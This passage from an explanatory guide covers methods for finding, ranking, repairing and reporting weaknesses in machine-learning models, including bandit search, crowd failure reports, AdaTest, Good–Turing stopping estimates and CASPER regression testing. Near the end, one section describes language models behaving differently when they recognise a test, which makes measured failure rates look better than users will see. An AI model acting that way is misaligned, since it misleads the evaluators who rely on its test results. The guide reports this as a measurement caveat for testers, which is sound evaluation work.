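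| Check | Cluster | Model's answer | A's score afterwards | B's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | wrong | – | – |
| 2 | B | right | 2.18 | 1.18 |
| 3 | A | right | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| 4 | A | wrong | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| 5 | B | right | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| 6 | A | wrong | 1.70 | 1.34 |
| 7 | A | right | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| 8 | A | wrong | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| 9 | A | wrong | 1.51 | 1.48 |
| 10 | A | right | 1.38 | 1.52 |

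The person finds five errors in eight checks of A and none in two checks of B. If they had checked each cluster five times, they would have found three errors in A, plus any in three more checks of B. The program went back to B at the fifth check because one right answer is weak evidence that the model does well there, and it would go back again at the eleventh. Two right answers are also weak evidence, because if the model were wrong on 30% of B, the first two checks would find no errors 49% of the time.

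The full rule also gives older results less weight as a cluster empties, because removing checked inputs changes the share of errors among the rest. A result's weight is the number of inputs left now divided by the number left just after that result was recorded. After eight checks, the first result has a weight of 0.99 in a cluster of 500 inputs and 0.36 in a cluster of 12.

On the cat and dog pictures, the whole method came closer to the best possible total reward than checking inputs at random, those with the lowest confidence, or those least like the training data. It beat the last of these even though it doesn't use the training data. However, the budget was 20% of the confident predictions, which could mean thousands of labels on a large data set. The method also assumes that errors cluster together and that the recorded features can separate them. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge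 that without such features, no algorithm could do better than checking blindly.

### Rewarding new kinds of error

A bandit algorithm tends to keep sampling from a group that has yielded many errors. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that Lakkaraju and colleagues' reward is the same for a near-copy of a known error as for a new kind of error. The reward also does not depend on whether the errors show how far a weak region extends, or on whether an error lies among many inputs or few.

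Their alternative rewards a set of errors for how well it covers all the inputs under consideration:

reward = Σ (model's confidence on *x*) × (similarity of *x* to the nearest error found)

where the sum runs over every input *x*. Suppose the model is 100% confident throughout, and the first error has a similarity of 0.8 to each of 100 inputs around it. The reward is 80. A near-copy that raises those similarities to 0.85 adds only 5. An error in an untouched region of 30 inputs, again with a similarity of 0.8, adds 24. Under Lakkaraju and colleagues' reward, each of the three would count the same.

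Finding the best possible set of inputs is impractical, so the program picks them one at a time. For each unchecked input, it multiplies the estimated probability of an error by the coverage that an error there would add, then asks a person to label whichever input has the highest product. It starts with estimates based on the model's confidence and updates them for a whole cluster after each answer.

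On four data sets, Bansal and Weld's method collected 24% to 46% more reward than the bandit, and 48% to 74% of what a similar program could collect if it knew all the errors in advance. The comparison favours their method because the bandit was designed for a different reward. On a classifier trained without black cats, the first five errors the bandit found were mostly striped cats near a cage, while their method found a more varied set.

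For images, though, they compared raw pixels, so two pictures that exposed the same underlying problem could count as separate discoveries. The reward can also undervalue rare but dangerous failures, as PlaneSpot's ranking can.

*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) looks for overconfidence, where a model is wrong more often than its confidence implies, because some confident errors are expected. A well-calibrated model that is 90% confident on each of 200 inputs should get about 20 of them wrong, so only a count well above that, such as 50, would reveal a weakness.

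### Asking people to contradict a rule

In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) go beyond existing data by asking people to write new inputs. An algorithm first learns short rules that approximate the model's confident predictions. For film reviews, a rule might be that a review is positive if it contains "best" but not "bad".

A crowdworker then sees a review that fits the rule and that the model confidently called positive. If the review is actually negative, the worker reports the error. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still fits the rule, such as "The best part was leaving early", and may give up if they can't. A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next, based on how often each one has led to errors.

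Workers on Mechanical Turk tried this on film reviews, food reviews and text messages. After subtracting the cost of the work, the method collected 68%, 32% and 69% more reward, respectively, than Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit algorithm. The existing data and the workers' own writing each supplied a substantial share of the errors, so neither source alone would have done as well.

The rules seem to have mattered more than the bandit. Choosing rules at random worked about as well as using the bandit, while showing workers no rule gave much worse results on two of the three data sets. The exception was film reviews, where the rules described the model's behaviour poorly, with a precision of only 61%. The models in these tests classified text by which words it contained, so rules about words suited them. A large language model would be much harder to summarise this way.

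### Grouping people's descriptions of failures

People often notice things about a failure that no feature or embedding records. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) collected these observations as "failure reports", short descriptions of how or why a model went wrong. They asked people why a binary classifier had failed, since how it failed is obvious when there are only two possible answers, and how a captioning model had failed, since a caption can be wrong in many ways.

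Their main test used a classifier that is over 99% accurate at detecting whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. Mechanical Turk workers each looked at three of its errors and earned $1 for about five minutes' work. They wrote 163 reports, attributing the errors to causes such as rimless frames or reflections. The developer had to find the errors first, which required labelled data. After release, users could report failures that aren't in any test set.

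Cabrera and colleagues' program, Deblinder, extracts key phrases from the reports and uses embeddings to place them on a two-dimensional map. Related phrases such as "frames" and "rims" appear close together, and common ones appear larger. A developer can click on a phrase to read the reports that mention it, then collect those that seem to describe the same weakness. "Frisbee" stood out in the reports on the captioning model, which kept describing standing dogs as holding one.

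Like clusters of errors, the reports contain only failures, so each hypothesis still needs checking. The stated reasons are also guesses. The people with clear frames, for example, may all have worn them low on the nose. Deblinder lets developers search the web for new pictures that fit a hypothesis, or edit a picture (by darkening the frames, say) and see whether the model's answer changes.

Ten people with at least three years of experience in machine learning tried Deblinder for up to an hour each. Eight got their ideas from the map, and the other two started with suspicions of their own. Seven proposed that the model had trouble with thin, clear or missing rims, five proposed dark lenses, and four proposed covered eyes. Everyone read the same 163 reports, so some agreement was to be expected. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have done as well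 by looking through the errors without Deblinder.

Cabrera and colleagues got better evidence from a retraining experiment, in which they added 673 web photographs chosen to match the common hypotheses, mainly clear glasses and covered faces. For comparison, they added either 644 web photographs of people with and without glasses or 600 more images from the original data. The targeted photographs gave the best results at almost every training set size, though the advantage shrank as the set grew to tens of thousands of images. The researchers measured performance on the whole test set, so the experiment shows that the photographs helped but not that the model got better at recognising rimless glasses in particular.

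Failure reports depend on people understanding what they see. Participants in the study thought most people could describe mistakes in captions or pedestrian detection, but not in financial data. For X-rays, radiologists would have to provide the reports.

### Taking turns with a language model

Thinking of new inputs is slow work for a person and quick work for a language model, but a language model often gets the correct answer wrong. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, divided the work accordingly. In their program, AdaTest, a person starts with a few test sentences on a topic and says how the target model should respond. The search then repeats these steps:

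1. AdaTest shows a language model (GPT-3 in the experiments) about seven of the tests, usually with the worst failures last because later examples influence its output more.
2. The language model writes 25 to 150 similar tests.
3. The target model answers them all, and AdaTest sorts them by how badly it did.
4. The person looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into narrower topics.

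The tests the person keeps become examples for the next round, which pushes the search towards inputs that are valid and difficult. One person began with "This is not good", which a commercial sentiment classifier correctly labelled negative. A few rounds later, the classifier labelled "I didn't think the eggs were very good" positive with 94% confidence.

In one study, ten experts tested two models in eight-minute sessions, using AdaTest for some tasks and CheckList, a tool that fills in sentence templates, for others. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In another study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political comments that a filter would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they typed every comment themselves.

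The second figure is probably somewhat high because participants always used the manual tool first on each topic, so they had already learned something about the filter when they switched. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that learning could account for at most a factor of 2.5, which would still leave a fourfold improvement. Both studies counted failing sentences rather than distinct weaknesses. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but 20 varied sentences can still fail for the same reason.

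The political study also showed how much it matters who writes the comments. Half the participants were progressive and half conservative, and each wrote comments for both sides. Other people on each side then judged the comments written for their side, and were about twice as likely to say they might post a comment if its writer shared their politics. A language model can supply many more sentences, but it doesn't make up for testers who don't know the group they are writing for.

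After retraining the target model on the failures, the person runs the search again, because fixing one weakness can create another. When the researchers taught a model that neutral statements about immigration aren't negative, it began to label almost any statement on the topic neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". They found these mistakes in another round and corrected them with further training.

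### The same idea with photographs

AdaVision, the program in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, searches for existing pictures instead of writing new inputs. A person types a description such as "stop sign", and the program uses CLIP to find matching photographs in a collection of five billion. The person marks a few of the target model's answers as right or wrong. The program then combines the description's embedding with those of up to three of the marked photographs, preferring failures, and retrieves pictures close to the result. If the model missed a snow-covered sign, the next batch should contain more snow-covered signs. GPT-3 also suggests new descriptions based on those that led to many failures.

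Forty people tested three strong vision models, once with the full program and once with a version that searched only for the words they typed. The two rounds came in random order and lasted 15 to 20 minutes each. People found nearly twice as many failures with the full program. More importantly, 12 of the 40 found at least two separate weaknesses with it, while only one did with the simpler version. They also rated the task's difficulty at 3.1 out of 5 with the full program, compared with 4.1 with the simpler one.

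The weaknesses found with AdaVision also appeared in new photographs. ViT-H/14, the strong classifier, failed on 28% of the pictures matching AdaVision's descriptions, compared with fewer than 9% of those matching Domino's captions. ResNet-50, an older classifier, failed on 57% of the same AdaVision pictures, so many of the weaknesses weren't specific to the model people had tested. The comparison with Domino doesn't isolate the value of human judgement, because AdaVision could draw on five billion photographs, while Domino had only an ordinary test set, on which the strong classifier made few errors to cluster.

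The developers then trained the strong classifier on 600 photographs from the weak groups. Its accuracy on other pictures from those groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, compared with 82.5% after training on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects. Overall accuracy didn't change. The developers also checked for the kind of side effect found with AdaTest. The classifier had mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, so they tested it on real consommé and on similar contrasting subjects, and found no decline in accuracy.

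AdaVision depends on CLIP and pictures from the web, so it probably wouldn't work well on X-rays or satellite images. CLIP is also less reliable when a description involves several relations between objects.

### Giving people more control, or less

A person using AdaTest has limited influence over what the language model suggests. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaTest++, a version that gives users more control. They can ask for particular tests in plain words, see all topics in a tree with counts of passes and failures, and mark an answer "not sure". The program also offers request templates with blanks to fill in, based on how six experts had worked. One expert noticed that a sentiment classifier misread "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would fail on other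 sentences that start well and end badly. A template lets a less experienced user test such a guess on dozens of sentences.

Six industry practitioners used AdaTest++ for half an hour each and found 0.83 failures per minute, which is within the range of earlier studies of AdaTest. Together they covered 26 topics, including some that had received little attention in research on bias, such as Catholicism and gun control. No group used the original program for comparison, so it is uncertain whether the extra control helped. The "not sure" button was useful, particularly for a question-answering model, for which each person marked about six answers "not sure". Many of these were answers to questions of taste, which suggests that the developers hadn't decided what a good answer would be.

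More recent systems need less human work. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a workflow in which a developer's test set grows along with the instructions given to a language model. Its first step generates difficult cases, and 64% of them were real failures under rules written in advance for four imaginary users. The rate was 50% when a language model was simply asked for inputs that would cause failures, and 3% when it was asked for typical inputs. Most of the improvement over typical inputs therefore came from asking for difficult cases.

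*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes a system that asks meeting assistants questions about transcripts and uses an evaluator's feedback to plan the next questions. The system found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing. This works because the evaluator can check answers against the transcript. People are still useful for judgments that are harder to automate, such as whether a political comment is acceptable or whether a caption would mislead a blind user.

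### Finding more examples of a known weakness

Once a person has noticed a weakness in a few examples, a program can help find the rest. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a person labels whether each of a handful of errors belongs to the slice, meaning the group of errors that share the weakness, and a small classifier learns to recognise it from those labels. The program then selects the examples on which the classifier is least certain, has the person label them, retrains the classifier and repeats. Labels for these borderline cases usually improve the classifier more than labels for random ones.

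The researchers tested this on online comments, using embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B. The best result was for comments that had drawn a "disagree" reaction from readers. A small neural network recognised these comments with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, out of 12,504 available. But it needed careful tuning, and a simpler classifier on the same embeddings reached only 81.0% with 3,500 labels. The published figures are the highest that each setup reached on the test data, so a developer who has to choose settings without knowing the answers should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

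Accuracy can be misleading here too. If 80% of the comments were outside the slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate but find none of the comments in it. A developer should check how many of the slice's comments the classifier finds.

A few hundred labels were enough for the simpler classifier to learn the slices of comments that mention women or Christians, probably because such comments share obvious words. The "disagree" and "sad" slices barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels, since people can disagree with a comment on any subject.

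The experiment used slices already defined in the data set and assumed that an annotator could reliably say whether each comment belonged. A developer who has just noticed a weakness may still be working out which cases it covers. Three of the people who tried Deblinder had this difficulty, and one couldn't decide between "face is obstructed" and the narrower "hair is covering their face". Labels collected under the first description would have to be redone for the second.

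## Deciding when to stop, what to repair and what to report

A search that finds nothing makes a serious weakness less likely, but often not by much. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a model has one serious error slice, and runs a method that finds about half of such slices, roughly the share that the best method found on everyday photographs in Plumb and colleagues' tests. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 67%. Repeating the same search wouldn't help much, because it would tend to miss the same slices.

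The developer can still estimate how likely continuing the search is to find a new kind of failure, and how high the failure rate in ordinary use could be.

### The chance that the next failure is a new kind

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate the chance of seeing something never seen before, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains it through their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. The Good–Turing estimate is

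chance that the next submission is a new type = types seen exactly once / number of submissions

Suppose judges have confirmed 400 crowd submissions as failures and sorted them by type, and 30 types have appeared only once. The chance that the next confirmed failure is a new type is about 30/400, or 7.5%. This is because a submission picked at random from the 400 has a 7.5% chance of being the only one of its type, which would make it new to someone who had seen only the other 399.

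*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) introduced the estimate to software testing. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many generated inputs, on a JPEG image library and treated each path through the code as a type. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After a day, the chance was below one in a million, and the expected wait for a new path had risen from 1.5 minutes to 15. The fuzzer never crashed the library, even after a week. Since a crash would have counted as something new, the estimate also gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one.

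A developer can use the estimate to decide when to stop. If each valid submission costs $4, including the judging, finding the next new type will cost about $53. If another 400 submissions leave only 12 types seen once, the chance that the next submission reveals a new type drops to 12/800, or 1.5%, and the expected cost rises to about $267. That may still be worth paying if the failures are dangerous.

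A related formula, which Böhme also uses, gives a rough minimum for the number of types nobody has found yet:

unseen types ≥ (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice)

With 30 types seen once and 15 seen twice, at least 30 more are probably out there.

These figures are rough with only 400 submissions. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is below 1/*n*, which puts the typical error under five percentage points here. A stricter guarantee, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) takes from earlier work, says that with 95% probability the error is no larger than

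1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *n*)

For 400 submissions this is 26 points, so the guarantee only rules out a true chance above about 33%.

### When the estimate goes wrong

The 7.5% holds only if the same crowd keeps searching in the same way. Böhme's fuzzer did not meet this condition, because it kept and varied inputs that had reached new code. Ten minutes into one run, it had covered 70.5% of the code. A forecast based on rare items predicted 71.7% coverage after five more minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) developed estimators for searches like this, where the chance of finding a particular error rises over time. People who build on each other's successful attacks probably cause the same problem.

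Payment can bias the estimate in the other direction. If workers earn nothing for repeating a known trick, they stop submitting repeats, and types that many people could have found are still counted as seen once. A developer who pays for novelty should therefore ask workers to log repeats too, perhaps for a small payment.

A low estimate may also mean only that this crowd has run out of ideas. Anthropic's staff found a class of attacks missing from the data of 324 crowdworkers, and Singapore's experts raised regional prejudices that an American test had left out. It makes sense to bring in different people before stopping, and to start a new count for them.

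The result also depends on how finely the judges sort the failures. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extended the Good–Turing idea to estimate how much of a model's use falls into categories with too few examples. They sorted motion-sensor recordings from two people into 14 activities, and the share of use in thinly covered categories rose as they split these by sensor tilt and movement intensity into 78 categories. In a set of 275 hospital admissions, they put the share in categories with fewer than five examples at about 95%, as one would expect with so few patients spread over detailed diagnosis codes. The judges should agree on what counts as a separate type before anyone computes the estimate.

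One submission can also contain several new types. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an example in which a single test run enters a rarely used part of a program and reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code. After 100 runs, the usual formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. The paper instead counts the runs that contain at least one item seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the paper's full method had a median error one-fifth as large as the usual formula's. In the crowd example, if the 30 types seen once came from only 22 submissions, the estimate would be 22/400, or 5.5%.

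### No failures in a random sample

A developer who wants to know how often ordinary users will see a failure needs a random sample of real requests, because the Good–Turing estimate only describes a search. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 requests this is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%, so a developer who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. For large samples, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

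A rate of 0.3% could still mean 3,000 failures a day for a product that handles a million requests. Getting the limit down to 0.01% would take about 30,000 requests without a failure. The limit for a small slice is much higher. A slice that makes up 2% of requests has about 20 in the sample of 1,000, and finding no failures among those 20 only shows that the slice's failure rate is below about 14%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they miss one in five, the overall limit rises from 0.3% to nearly 0.4%.

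### Ranking the findings

Most searches return more weaknesses than a developer can fix before release. PlaneSpot's ranking, error rate times number of errors, reflects how common a weakness is in the test data but not how common it will be in use or how much harm it does. A better starting point is

expected harm = share of use × failure rate × severity

Suppose a company has four findings about a model that detects objects from a moving car. The company assigns a severity of 1 to a harmless mistake and 100 to a potentially fatal one. The last column shows harm per 100,000 photographs, with a 95% range that reflects only uncertainty in the failure rate.

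| Finding | Share of use | Failures in validation sample | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs in snow | 0.1% | 16 of 40 | 100 | 4,000 (2,600–5,500) |
| Pedestrians with umbrellas | 0.2% | 2 of 10 | 100 | 4,000 (1,100–10,200) |
| Bicycles behind railings | 0.5% | 9 of 80 | 10 | 560 (300–1,000) |
| Parked cars at dusk | 4% | 64 of 800 | 1 | 320 (250–400) |

Parked cars cause the most failures, 320 per 100,000 photographs, but the least harm. The first two findings, stop signs and pedestrians with umbrellas, tie but call for different next steps. The company knows enough about stop signs to start a repair. It has seen only ten pedestrians with umbrellas, so it should first collect more photographs of them, and quickly, because the problem could be the worst on the list.

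The severity numbers are judgements, and changing them can reorder the table. The company should choose them before it sees the totals, preferably with input from people the failures would harm. Some failures may be serious enough to block a release however rarely they occur. Pal and colleagues suggest a similar weighting for categories with little coverage, where a developer has no reliable failure rate but can still say which mistakes would be worst.

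### Repairing one weakness and worsening another

The usual repair is to collect more examples of the weak slice and retrain. This worked for AdaVision's image classifier, whose accuracy on the weak slices rose by almost 19 points without lowering its overall accuracy. But retraining can have side effects when the model relies on several misleading cues.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built composite pictures to test this, each showing a car, a background and one other object. The model has to say whether the car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training pictures, 95% of city cars had a city background and 95% had a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appeared with country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates.

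An ordinary model was right on 97.6% of pictures with the same mix as the training data. Li and colleagues then tried four methods that use labels for the object, but not the background, to stop the model from relying on the object. All four made the model rely more on the background. The table compares the ordinary model with the worst case, a method that resamples the training data.

| Test pictures | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
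|---|---|---|
| Same mix as training data | 97.6% | 93.1% |
| Only the object is unusual | 86.6% | 95.6% |
| Only the background is unusual | 82.2% | 32.9% |
| Both are unusual | 28.8% | 30.7% |

The repair fixed the problem it targeted. But the background still indicated the right answer for 95% of the training pictures, so the model relied on the background instead, and its gap on unusual backgrounds grew from 15.4 points to 60.2. A developer who tracked only the worst group, the pictures where both cues were unusual, would have seen a small improvement and missed the wider gap on unusual backgrounds.

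Using labels for both cues reduced both gaps, though overall accuracy fell to between 71.1% and 91.6%, depending on the method. Li and colleagues' own method kept overall accuracy at 96.7% and both gaps below three points. The developer doesn't have to label each picture but does have to know which kinds of cue to correct, so the method can't help with a cue that the search missed.

The effect may be milder outside such extreme data. On ordinary photographs, a standard classifier used watermarks to recognise cardboard boxes, and adding a watermark raised its accuracy on boxes by 30 points. Training it to ignore texture increased the gain to 36 points, but the test had only 50 pictures of boxes, so the difference is three pictures. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists how such cues interact in language models as a subject for future research.

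When retraining fails or takes too long, the developer can restrict how people use the model, for example by sending difficult inputs to a person. The restriction also needs testing, because the filter that selects those inputs may miss some. In the earlier example, the model made 120 errors on a slice of 200 inputs. A filter that recognises 90% of that slice would still leave 20 inputs for the model, which would get about 12 of them wrong.

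### Keeping some failures back

If a developer trains on every failure the search found, none are left to test whether the repair worked or the model just memorised the answers. It's safer to split the cases first, for instance by training on 80 of 120 and keeping 40 for the retest. If the retrained model gets 78 of the 80 right but only 18 of the 40, it has learned the examples but not how to handle that kind of input in general.

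A random split may put near copies in both parts, so one worker's 20 variations on a trick should all go into the same part, as should frames from the same video. If the developer tries five repairs and keeps the one that scores best on the 40 held-back cases, that score is probably too high, and the final model should be tested on new cases. The retest should include inputs that resemble the weak slice but have a different correct answer, like the pictures of real consommé in AdaVision's retest.

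### Choosing which slices to retest

Side effects can appear anywhere, so ideally a developer would rerun every test after every change. This is expensive for agents, which may take many steps on each task. In *CASPER* (August 2026), Muse, Briand and colleagues describe a program that runs a few tests from each slice and predicts which slices have become worse. They tried it on a bug-fixing agent, using a benchmark of 500 software bugs.

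CASPER first describes each of the old version's attempts with ten numbers from its log, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent kept editing the same file. An evolutionary algorithm then tries many ways of dividing the bugs into slices. It favours slices in which the attempts have similar numbers and nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, so that a few bugs can represent the rest.

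After a change, the new version attempts one to four bugs from each slice. A classifier trained on earlier changes predicts whether the slice got worse, got better or stayed the same. It uses the change in the failure rate on the sampled bugs and the share of the slice they represent. CASPER puts the slices it expects to be worse at the top and orders them by how much the agent's behaviour changed in ways that predict success or failure.

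Muse and colleagues tested two changes of language model and two changes to the agent's instructions:

| Change | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different family of model | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Newer model, same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First change of instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of instructions | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

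Even the change that raised the average by almost 25 points worsened results on a fifth of the slices. Some of these declines may be noise, because one extra failure was enough to count a slice as worse and many slices had only five bugs.

CASPER's rankings beat a random order by 8% to 49%, measured by how early the worse slices appeared. The gain was only 8% with one bug per slice when the change was to a model from a different family. Using four bugs per slice raised the gain to at least 37% for every model change, but the developer has to run about 200 of the 500 bugs. Muse and colleagues reported whichever of 12 settings ranked the slices best, which probably overstates the gains. They compared the rankings only with random order, so it isn't clear whether CASPER does better than sorting slices by the change in their sampled failure rate.

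### Inputs that change after release

A model's error rate can rise after release, even if the model stays the same, because the inputs it handles badly become more common. In the example with 10,000 photographs, the model gets 60% wrong in a slice that makes up 2% of the data and 3.9% wrong elsewhere, for an overall error rate of 5%. If that slice is photographs with snow and it grows to 10% of the data in winter, the overall error rate becomes 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 3.9%, or 9.5%.

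Before release, the developer can prepare for this by calculating the overall rate for several plausible mixes of inputs. Afterwards, it can track how common each known weak slice is without labeling any answers. New kinds of input are harder to plan for. Having people check a small random sample every month would reveal some of them and show whether the zero-failure limit still holds.

### Models that recognise a test

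A language model may behave differently if something in its instructions suggests that it is being tested. If a retrained model fails a test less often than the old version but its outputs more often mention being tested, the lower failure rate could reflect better behaviour, recognition of the test, or both.

A developer can at least count the runs in which the model's output mentions a test and report them separately. Suppose a model fails in 10 of 200 runs (5%). If its output mentions a test in 120 runs and it fails in two of those, it fails in eight of the other 80 (10%). The higher figure may be closer to the rate users will see, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Testing with requests that closely resemble real ones reduces this problem, and the random sample after release is a further check.

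### What a release report should state

Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know how the developer searched as well as what it found. A release report should state:

- which version of the model the developer tested, with which instructions, filters and tools, and what it has changed since;
- where the test data came from, when the developer collected it, and which expected users, languages or conditions it leaves out;
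- which search methods the developer used and with what settings, and for a crowd, how many people took part, who they were, how long they had, how they earned money and how many attempts they made, including the unsuccessful ones;
- how many slice hypotheses the developer tested, how many passed, and how it corrected for testing so many;
- for each confirmed weakness, a precise description, the number of failures and inputs in the validation sample, the range of plausible failure rates, the model's ordinary failure rate, the expected share of use and the severity;
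- who decided which answers were wrong, and how often they disagreed;
- the number of submissions and of failure types seen once, if the report gives a Good–Turing estimate, and the size and source of the random sample, if it gives a limit on the failure rate;
- what the developer repaired, how the new version did on the held-back cases, and which other slices got worse;
- how often the model mentioned being tested, with separate failure rates for those runs;
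- which weaknesses remain, what restrictions apply because of them, who accepted the remaining risk, and what change in use or performance would lead the developer to test again or withdraw the model.
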